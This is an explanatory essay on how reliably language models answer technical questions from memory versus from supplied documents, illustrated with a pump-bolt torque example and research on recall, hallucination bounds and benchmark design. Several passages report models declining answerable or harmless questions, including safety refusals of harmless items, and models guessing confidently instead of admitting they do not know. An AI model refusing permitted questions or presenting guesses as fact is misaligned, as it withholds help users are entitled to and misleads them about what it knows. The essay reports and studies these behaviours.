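# How reliable language models are when answering technical questions from memory and from supplied documents

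## Two ways a language model can answer a technical question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People now ask these models technical questions in medicine, law, engineering and software. An answer can draw on what the model learned from its training text, which researchers call its parametric knowledge and most people would call its memory. It can also use a document that a person or a piece of software supplies with the question.

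A mechanic reassembling a Goulds 3196, an industrial pump, might want the maximum torque for the casing bolts. The pump has an MTi frame (one of Goulds' sizes), a ductile iron casing with 150-pound flanges, and A307 Grade B bolts with dry threads. A table near the back of Goulds' *Model 3196 i-FRAME Installation, Operation, and Maintenance Manual* lists the maximum as 80 newton-metres, or 59 pound-feet.

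Suppose the mechanic asks a model that has no manual, and it replies 53 pound-feet. Goulds Pumps (2010) recommends that torque for a dry fastener of the same diameter, 5/8 inch, and the same bolt standard, but in the manual for a different pump, the 3996. A model trained on many torque tables could easily produce the number. It is about a tenth too low, and an experienced mechanic might not notice the error. The mechanic can ask again to see whether the number changes, or ask for a source, but the model would produce the citation from memory too. To verify the number, the mechanic has to find the manual, so the model has saved no work.

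Now suppose the model has the page and replies that the MTi row gives 59 pound-feet. The mechanic can check that row to confirm the frame, bolt diameter, casing material, thread condition and unit. This is worth doing even with the right page, because a model can misread a table, and the same row also contains 53, the newton-metre value for lubricated threads. A reader with the page open can catch such a mistake in seconds.

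### Weights and the context window

A model's weights are the numbers inside it, often many billions of them. During training, software runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to make each word that actually came next slightly more probable. If thousands of documents repeat a fact, the model becomes more likely to produce sentences that agree with it. But nobody enters facts into the model, so it has no entry for casing bolts, for example, that anyone could look up or correct. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) note in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* that training does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, that developers cannot directly update or remove a fact afterwards, and that their own model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers" when unsure.

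The context window is the text a model takes in when it writes a reply, including instructions, the question, earlier parts of the conversation and any documents. It has a maximum length, and reading it doesn't change the model's weights. The prompt in *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of models adapted to single documents, is typical. It first tells the model to answer "using only the information provided", then has slots for the document and the question and a blank for the answer.

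That instruction cannot switch off the model's memory, because the model reads the document with the same weights that store what it learned in training. Supplying a document adds a source of information without removing what the model remembers from training.

### From question to answer in a retrieval system

One pump manual may fit in a context window. A company's whole archive usually will not, so something has to choose which pages go in. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the standard arrangement: a retriever searches a collection for relevant passages, and a generator, which is the language model itself, writes the answer with those passages in its context window. *Beyond Words* (2024), a study of language models in risk analysis, describes the usual routine, and the mechanic's question would go through it like this:

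1. In advance, software splits the manuals into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores the embeddings.
2. When the question arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too.
3. The retriever compares the question with the stored passages and returns the closest few.
4. The software puts those passages and the question into one prompt, and the generator writes the reply.

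The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their retriever gave a passage $z$ a probability that depended on how well its embedding $\mathbf{d}(z)$ lined up with the embedding $\mathbf{q}(x)$ of the question $x$:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

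In one version of the system, the generator then scored a possible answer $y$ against each of the top passages separately, and the system added up the results, giving more say to passages that the retriever had ranked highly:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the next piece of the answer and $y_{1:i-1}$ is what the generator has written so far. Many current systems skip the sum and paste several passages into one prompt. The last term still shows what retrieval changes, because without $z$ it would describe a model answering from memory.

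One practical advantage is that an operator can replace the collection without retraining anything. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. Accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia, and to 4% for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 Wikipedia. An operator can update a technical manual in the same way, but an old edition left in the collection can lead to outdated answers.

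All of this depends on the retriever finding a sufficient passage, one that contains everything needed to answer the question. The pump manual shows how easily a search can miss such a passage. Its general bolt-torque table has a row for casing bolts, but for the 3196 that row only refers the reader to a second table. The row does give a figure of 53 pound-feet, but it is for dry casing bolts on the 3198, a neighbouring model with the same frame.

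### Closed-book and open-book answers

Researchers name the two conditions after school exams. In a closed-book test the model gets only the question, while in an open-book test it also gets documents. *A-VERT* (2025), a paper on automatically marking model answers, classifies a test as open-book if the question or its accompanying context contains the information needed for the answer. Roberts and colleagues used "open-book" for a harder test, in which the system must first find the information in a large collection. The same model can score very differently under these two definitions of "open-book", because *A-VERT*'s assumes that the search has already succeeded.

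Testers also have to enforce closed-book conditions now that models come with web search and code tools. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), an engineering test, uses a closed-book prompt stating that the model has no tools, code execution or internet access and must do all calculations in its reply. This rule is sensible for mechanics problems, but a wrong answer may then come from an arithmetic error rather than a gap in memory.

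Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into sentences with a missing word and counted how often a model's top prediction for that word was right. BERT-large, the strongest model they tried, got 16.1% of birthplaces and 1.4% of birth dates right, although its wrong answers were generally of the right type, such as a city where a city belonged. Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a model called T5 to answer ordinary questions without documents, and named the task closed-book question answering. On Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, their score rose from 25.9% with 220 million weights to 32.6% with 11 billion. Later that year, Lewis and colleagues reached 44.5% on the same set with RAG, using a generator with only 400 million weights, against 36.6% for the best closed-book T5 in their comparison. These models are tiny and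 weak by current standards, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the experimental design has lasted much better.

### The claim, and three questions inside it

There is good initial evidence that language models answer specialist questions more reliably from supplied documents than from memory. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the two conditions in small models whose training text can be inspected. When given a passage containing the answer, the models were 1.9 to 2.4 times as accurate on Natural Questions as they were from memory, even though the passages came from their own training data. The gain was smallest in the largest models, so it would be rash to assume the same ratio for much larger ones.

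A model can still answer wrongly when it is given a passage that contains the answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) collected questions that models had got wrong from memory and asked them again with a real document that contained the right answer. Averaged over six question sets, Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, answered 77.0% correctly, repeated its old answer in only 1.6% of cases, and gave a new wrong answer in 21.3%. Using documents also requires storage, as well as computing for every query. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid the online search by training retrieved knowledge into an add-on memory, so the boundary between the two ways of answering is not entirely fixed.

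Technical questions are hard to answer from memory because the facts are rare in training text and the answers are exact. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that Granite-3.1-8B, answering from memory, scored 58.7% on what drugs treat but 12.8% on when patients should not take them, information that appears less often in published text. Manuals also change between editions. For example, Goulds renamed the 3196 pump's MTX frame MTi and moved newton-metres ahead of pound-feet. Many technical documents are also private, so a model may never have trained on them.

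"Reliable" in the claim can refer to three things that people often confuse: whether the answer is true, whether the supplied documents support it, and whether the model abstains (declines to answer or says that it does not know) when it should. The pump question shows how a model can meet one of these standards but not another.

| Text supplied | Reply (lb-ft) | True? | Supported? | Should the model have abstained? |
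|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3196 casing-bolt table | 59 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3196 casing-bolt table | 53 | No | No | No, the answer was there |
| 3996 fastener table, cut off from its title | 53 | No | Yes | Yes, nothing identifies the pump |
| None | 59 | Yes | No | Only if 59 was a lucky guess |

An answer is true if it matches the facts, but tests usually estimate this by comparing the answer with a stored reference answer, which can be a poor approximation. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong and found that only 62% clearly were. The others used different wording, gave a correct answer missing from the reference list, or responded to a question that had no fixed answer without more context.

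A grounded answer is one whose claims the supplied documents support. This makes it checkable but not necessarily true, as the 3996 table shows. It also doesn't establish where the answer came from, since a model with the right page in its context window might still produce 59 from memory. In *ConSens*, Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) try to measure whether a model used a document by comparing how predictable an answer is to the model with the document and without it. If the document makes the answer much more predictable, the model probably relied on it. Models do sometimes answer from memory even when given documents. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

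"Hallucination" usually means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but some studies count only false statements, and others count anything that goes beyond the supplied text, even if it is correct. Hallucination figures from different studies therefore cannot be compared without first checking how each study defines the term.

Abstention needs its own score, because accuracy treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike. In *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) add a measure called truthfulness, the share of replies that are either correct or abstentions. If two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, both have an accuracy of 60%. If the first then gets the other 40 wrong and the second declines all 40, the first has a truthfulness of 60% and the second 100%. A system that declined every question would also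 score 100%, so Kim and colleagues use a further score that penalises excessive refusal.

They also found that supplying documents changes when a model declines to answer, sometimes making it decline questions it could answer from memory. They allowed each model to decline if the supplied text was unhelpful and it did not know the answer. Then they paired unhelpful text with questions that the model had answered correctly from memory in at least seven of ten attempts. Llama 3 70B declined 43.3% of these questions.

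## Why recalling a fact is harder than reading it

A model can produce the mechanic's 59 pound-feet by copying the number from a page in its context window or by rebuilding it from its weights. Researchers have partly traced both processes, mostly in small models, and the differences between them explain much about when memory fails.

### Recalling a fact from the weights

Software first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its representation. These representations pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, attention moves information from one token's representation to another's, using many separate units called heads. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then changes each representation separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's representation into a probability for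 every possible next token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early models, use these parts to recall a fact. They took unfinished sentences that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), blocked parts of the computation and measured the damage. Their account has three steps:

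1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject, Beats Music, to the representation of its last token.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final position in the sentence.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the subject's representation, and "Apple" becomes the most probable next token.

Stopping the final position from drawing on the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens that the subject's representation most strongly suggested at each layer came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The top tokens could also include near misses. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand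 and Bangkok.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of several partial signals. If a sentence ends with "plays the sport of", some heads promote words connected with the person, including irrelevant ones, while others promote sports in general without favouring the right one. The model names the right sport if that sport gets the highest total. This suggests how a model might arrive at 53 pound-feet for the pump. If training has linked these bolts only weakly to 59, the general signal for plausible bolt torques may decide the answer. The same mechanism would also explain why the wrong answers in Petroni and colleagues' 2019 test were usually of the right type.

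Models differ in which components they use to recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated this kind of experiment on 17 models. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT family, as Geva and colleagues had found, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen the early attention layers contributed more. A large model from 2026 may therefore not store facts where GPT-2 did. In general, though, recall probably still depends on the question cueing an association that training has made strong enough.

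### Copying an answer from the context

A model can copy a fact from a supplied document without having stored the association itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models about it. In one example, the hidden sentence was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They then looked for attention heads that copied from the hidden sentence. A head counts as copying a token if it gives its highest attention to that token in the hidden sentence while the model is writing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies.

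Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, in models from four families. When Wu and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads, a model fluently recommended going to the beach instead. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less harm. The pattern was similar for questions about recent news articles, where switching off the retrieval heads cut the score by as much as 23.1%. Doing so hardly affected exam-style questions that the model answered directly, presumably because those answers came from its weights. It did lower performance when the model reasoned step by step, since the model then has to refer back to the question and its own earlier text.

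In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested retrieval with a passphrase of five random characters, which no model could have memorised. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, found the passphrase every time. Switching off 87 retrieval heads reduced its success rate to zero, while switching off 87 random heads made no difference.

Reading is easier mainly because a model can copy a new string after seeing it once in a document, whereas it can recall a string only if training left a usable trace of it in the weights. The part numbers and torque values in a manual are short, exact and hard to guess.

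Copying is only part of how a model uses a document. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that a strict copying test can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. A model would also need those heads to answer why a manual gives a lower torque for lubricated threads. A model can also copy the wrong text. Wu and colleagues saw cases in which the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the document. A model reading the pump table might make this error and copy 53, the figure for lubricated threads, instead of 59.

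Recalling a fact can also compete with copying one from the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which the prompt gave one capital city for a country and the model had memorised another. Some attention heads consistently made the model more likely to give the memorised city, and others the city in the prompt. Strengthening or weakening a single head of either kind could affect which city the model gave.

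### When a familiar name leads to a guess

Weak recall would do less harm if the model always declined to answer when it had nothing to recall. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, answer or decline. When they asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, it declined. They found a group of features (patterns of activity inside the model with a recognisable meaning) that pushes it towards declining by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this default, and the model answers.

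A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that activating the features made the model wrongly claim, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

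A technical product could easily have the same effect. A model may have been trained on hundreds of catalogues and sales pages that mention the "Goulds 3196" without ever learning its bolt torques. This is a guess based on a few case studies. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they needed unusually strong interventions to change the model's behaviour. They therefore think they found only part of the mechanism.

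### How often the answer appeared in training

If recall depends on the strength of a trace, it should improve when the training text repeats a fact. *NanoKnow* tests this with its small open models, called nanochat, which trained on 97 million documents. The researchers took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and looked for each answer in the training documents:

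1. A keyword search returned the 100 best-matching documents.
2. A program kept the documents that contained the answer as a string of text.
3. A separate language model read the text around the string and judged whether it really answered the question.

The third step removed coincidental matches, such as a document about Icelandic musicians that contained "Rihanna", the expected answer to a question about who Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about. In the end, 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items had an answer in the training text. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights answered only 0.8% of the remaining Natural Questions items and 1.5% of the remaining SQuAD items correctly from memory.

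The researchers then grouped the answerable questions by the number of documents that contained the answer: 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, or more than 50. For most questions, the number was 20 or fewer. Closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high in the group with the most documents as in the group with the fewest. With a passage in the prompt, accuracy still rose with the number of documents, but more slowly, especially on SQuAD, so the passage made up for part of the disadvantage of rare facts.

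These are the results for one of the largest models, with 2.2 billion weights, on questions whose answers were in its training text:

| What the model received | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.3% | 22.8% |
| Question and a 200-word passage from the training text | 52.8% | 58.7% |
| Question and the original SQuAD passage | Not applicable | 77.9% |

The gap between the first two rows shows that training on a fact was often not enough for the model to produce it later.

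With the original SQuAD passage in the prompt, the model scored 77.9% on questions whose answers were in the training text and 73.7% on the rest. Prior knowledge could explain the gap, although the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, answered very few questions correctly from memory and read too poorly for a passage to help much. The best of them reached only 2.3% on Natural Questions with the passage.

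The researchers counted existing repetitions without changing the training text, so some questions with frequent answers may have been easier anyway. They also examined at most 100 documents per question, so the counts are rough. The direction of the effect fits the mechanism well, but nanochat is too small for its percentages to apply to a current commercial model.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

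A much larger model might fail on a rare fact because the fact is missing from its weights, or because the question does not prompt the model to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish these two causes. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and they collected eight answers to every question from each of 13 models.

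To test whether a model has encoded a fact, researchers give it the Wikipedia article up to the point just before the answer. The model then either completes the sentence or answers a direct question about the missing fact. This closely resembles the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. To test whether the model can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the article: two wordings of a question that follows the order of the text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two wordings of one that reverses it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

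If $c_q$ of the answers to a question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the score for that question is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A fact counts as encoded if $g(q)$ is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the article. It counts as known if $g(q)$ is above 0.5 on all four questions without the article. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding with "thinking" (writing intermediate reasoning before answering) turned off, so that the model could not work the answer out from other facts.

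Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, then among the strongest models, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, such models could not recall 25–33% of the facts (26–34% in the paper's results section). Thinking helped models built for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but 11–12% of all facts still could not be recalled.

Thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. If it mainly produced better guesses, one might expect it to help more with these facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. A larger model, by contrast, mainly encodes more facts. Between the smallest and largest versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

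Rare facts were harder to recall even when the model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited. GPT-5's recall also fell from 82.9% when questions followed the direction of the text to 74% when they reversed it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the model seems to have encoded the association but to have more trouble producing the answer. Ordinary rewording made no significant difference.

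The test for knowing a fact is stricter than the test for encoding it, though. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions, so a model that reliably answers three of them is counted as failing to recall it. A looser definition of knowing would shrink the gap between encoding and recall. The comparison of popular with unpopular pages is therefore stronger evidence than the size of the gap, because it applies the same rules to both groups.

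There are also good reasons not to apply the 95–98% figure to specialist facts. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and many other sites repeat its contents. Even the least-visited fifth of the pages are public encyclopedia articles. Calderon and colleagues also left out facts that change over time and questions with more than one acceptable answer, and they warn that their findings may not generalise beyond Wikipedia. A torque value from one edition of a manual may appear only in a single PDF table, or in a private archive that no developer has seen. In a technical domain, there may be many more facts that a model never stored, and thinking will do little to help it answer questions about those.

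### A floor on errors from memory

A model cannot recall a fact that never appeared in its training text, though it may be able to work it out. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the number of facts seen exactly once in training can be used to estimate how many were never seen, and that this estimate sets a floor on errors for calibrated models.

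The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can derive from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, published in 1977. A model has to learn that year from text, but it can add two numbers it has never seen together if it has learned the rules of arithmetic.

Suppose a training set contains ten statements about bolt torque. Pump A's torque appears four times, pump B's three times, and those of pumps C, D and E once each. Take out one statement at random. If it is about C, D or E, the other nine contain nothing about that pump, and this happens three times in ten. By the same reasoning, the next statement from the same source has roughly a 30% chance of being about a pump that the set does not mention. This is the Good–Turing estimate, from 1953:

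$$\text{chance that the next fact is new} \approx \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{\text{all training statements}} = \frac{3}{10}$$

The facts seen once are used here only to estimate the 30%. Even if the model learns the facts about pumps C, D and E perfectly, that 30% will still be about other pumps.

The second step uses calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Initial training pushes a model towards something similar, because it rewards matching how often things occur in real text. If familiar facts make up only 70% of real statements, a calibrated model can give them only about 70% of its probability. The other 30% goes to statements it has never seen, and nearly all of that goes to false ones, because plausible false statements far outnumber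 true ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by $N$, the number of training examples. $W$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibration.

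Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples, 20 million of which are the only mention of someone's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.20, and each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates. Subtracting the next two terms, about 0.005 and 0.015, gives a minimum error rate of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. At the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to about 8% with one million examples, and with 10,000 the formula gives no useful minimum.

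Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general link between writing statements and judging whether they are valid. A model's probabilities can be used to judge a statement by accepting it if its probability is above some threshold and rejecting it otherwise. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on a balanced version of this test. For a birthday that was absent from training, the error rate on the test is near 50%, so a model that gives a date anyway will nearly always be wrong.

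The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that the examples are independent and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests the earlier version of the bound empirically. It notes that the correction terms become negligible with realistic amounts of data, so the bound depends only on the share of facts that appear once in the training data and the model's miscalibration.

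Two other assumptions matter more to an engineer. The first is that questions cover facts in the same proportions as the training text. A mechanic who asks mostly about obscure parts can expect a higher error rate than the formula gives, while someone who asks about Einstein's birthday can expect a lower one. The second is that the facts follow no pattern, which is only partly true of bolt torque. A model could make a decent estimate from the bolt's diameter and material, but the exact figure in the manual also depends on the manufacturer's choices.

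The floor also doesn't apply to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of published papers, since a title usually appears on several web pages. Models have invented them anyway, so there must be other causes. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as a possible cause, and failed recall, as seen in WikiProfile, may be another.

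The most important objection is that a model does not have to answer. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into assistants. A program that answered only the questions in its database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its answers than in real text, but few users would mind.

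A model can avoid this minimum error rate by abstaining, but only if it can detect when it should. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this behavior to tests that reward guessing. Even perfect abstention would only prevent the false answer, and a mechanic who needed a torque value would still not have it.

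A supplied document provides the missing fact. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a text it is given, since one could check the answer against the text and filter out mistakes. They also thought their analysis justified having a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built entirely from its training data. The *NanoKnow* results support that idea, since models did better when they were given text from their own training data.

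### A checklist for sorting questions by risk

This evidence is enough to sort a domain's questions roughly before anyone tests a model on them. Here is a checklist, using the pump as an example:

| What to check | Lower risk from memory | Higher risk from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity: how many separate public texts give the answer? | What a centrifugal pump does | The casing-bolt torque for one frame size |
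| Exactness: does the answer have to be a precise number or identifier? | Whether lubricated threads need less torque than dry ones | The torque in pound-feet, or a part number |
| Recency: could the answer be newer than the model's training text? | The definition of a newton-metre | A safety notice from last month |
| Edition: do versions or similar products have different answers? | A principle that applies to every pump in the range | A value that differs between the 3196 and the 3198 |
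| Direction: does the question reverse the usual order of the text? | "What torque do these bolts need?" | "Which bolts need 59 pound-feet?" |

The five checks should not get equal weight. Recency alone can rule out recall, because a model cannot recall an arbitrary fact that did not exist when its training text was collected. Rarity has the best experimental support. Few people can search a commercial model's training data, but they can estimate rarity by counting the independent web pages that give the answer. For a private document, the count is probably zero. *NanoKnow*'s groups, which range from 1–5 documents to more than 50, are useless as cut-offs for other models, but those models should also recall an answer more reliably when more documents contain it.

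The evidence that exact answers are harder to recall is less direct. A precise answer has many plausible alternatives that are close but still wrong. An old result from Petroni and colleagues, in which far fewer birth dates than birthplaces were correct, also suggests this. The edition check is based mainly on how recall works. Two versions of a manual provide almost the same cue for different answers, and nothing in the weights reliably marks which one is current. The direction of the question matters least of the five if the model can think before answering. In WikiProfile, thinking cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

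The checklist works best on questions that people have really asked, such as those in a support log, because invented ones tend to be about well-known things. Many questions will need splitting. For example, "Why did the bolt fail, and what torque should I use?" combines a general explanation, which a model may well recall correctly, with a number that it should read from the manual.

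## Testing what a model knows without documents

A checklist gives only a rough idea of which questions a model will get wrong from memory. To find out how often it fails, someone has to ask it questions with known answers, give it no documents or tools, and count the results. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a good example to copy. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a group combining science, engineering and mathematics.

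### Writing questions with one answer

Jackson and colleagues took their facts from official documentation and well-recognised reference works, using the latest version where they could. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 turned the facts into questions, then revised or discarded the bad ones. Each question needed one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, and had to include any context the answer depended on, such as a software version.

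Some draft questions were ambiguous. One was about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Other drafts made sense only to someone looking at the source. The program rewrote a question about the error in "the example of super.prop" as a question about which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. It removed a question about when someone had last modified the Python 3.13 documentation, because a correct answer would not show any knowledge of Python.

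The pump question needs the same treatment, because "What torque do the casing bolts on a Goulds 3196 need?" has several right answers. It must specify the frame, casing material, flange rating, bolt grade, thread condition and unit. It can keep the manufacturer's name, because the manufacturer sets the value. Jackson and colleagues made a similar exception for law, where a question may have to cite a particular section of a statute. The test should exclude questions such as one asking for the number in the fourth row of the manual's table.

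AA-Omniscience also tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the test difficult. This helps a company rank models, since a question that every model answers correctly cannot distinguish between them. But removing easy questions raises the error rate by an unknown amount, so the scores are poor estimates of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. A maintenance team that wants such an estimate should test the model on a random sample of questions from its support log, including the easy ones.

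A test also loses its value if its questions get into training data. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of their test questions. Questions from a private support log are safer, as long as nobody posts them online.

### Asking the questions

The AA-Omniscience prompt states the topic and instructs the model to give only the answer, without an explanation. It also tells the model that it is better to say it does not know, or that it needs more context or tools, than to give a wrong answer. Without an instruction like this, a test cannot distinguish a model that recognises gaps in its knowledge from one that guesses.

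Small changes in this instruction can have large effects. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, with 0.25 billion to 24 billion weights, on 1,080 questions. Of these, 867 had answers and 213 did not, because they were about invented things or left out necessary information. A model's reliability score was the share of all questions that it either answered correctly or, when there was no answer, declined to answer.

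They gave three of the models several differently worded prompts. The standard prompt told the model that it was a careful question-answering system and should abstain "only when the answer is unknown or cannot be determined". A compact prompt asked for the same four lines of output in fewer words. Here are the results for two of the models:

| Model | Prompt | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Reliability |
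|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 41.4% | 11.3% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Compact | 37.5% | 72.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 27.7% | 80.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Compact | 36.2% | 47.4% | 38.4% |

The compact prompt made Llama decline far more often and Qwen far less often. Qwen's reliability score hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at it would miss the shift. These are small models, and current commercial ones may be less sensitive to wording. Still, it makes sense to test a model with the prompt it will be used with, and to repeat part of the test with a second wording.

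Unanswerable questions are worth including, but they are hard to write well. Meng and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise their unanswerable questions from words and letter sequences alone. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, it would correctly identify the unanswerable one about 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" helped it do so, which suggests that a language model might decline these questions because they look invented. A better unanswerable question for the pump might be a real one from the support log with the frame size removed.

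A tester also needs to count how often a model declines questions that have answers. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones. Refusals on safety grounds need a separate label because they don't show whether the model knew the answer. With the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 67% of the questions on those grounds, including harmless ones.

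### Grading the answers

AA-Omniscience puts each reply into one of four classes. Jackson and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The last column applies the same classes to the pump:

| Grade | Coal coke (answer: 24.8) | Casing bolts (answer: 59 lb-ft) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | 59 |
| Partially correct | 25 | About 60 |
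| Incorrect | 28.0 | 53 |
| Not attempted | Not certain without checking a table | Look it up in the manual |

People in each field have to decide what counts as partially correct. An engineer might well mark "about 60" as incorrect when the correct answer is a maximum of 59, because 60 exceeds the limit.

Jackson and colleagues had thousands of replies to grade, so they used another language model. They compared four candidates with human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the humans best. The grading instructions they gave it are inconsistent. They require numbers to be right to the last significant figure, yet one example accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73. Another accepts 100.2 million when the reference is 100 million, while a third gives only partial credit for 28.1 million when the reference is 28 million. Because the test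 includes many torque values, these contradictions could change a lot of grades.

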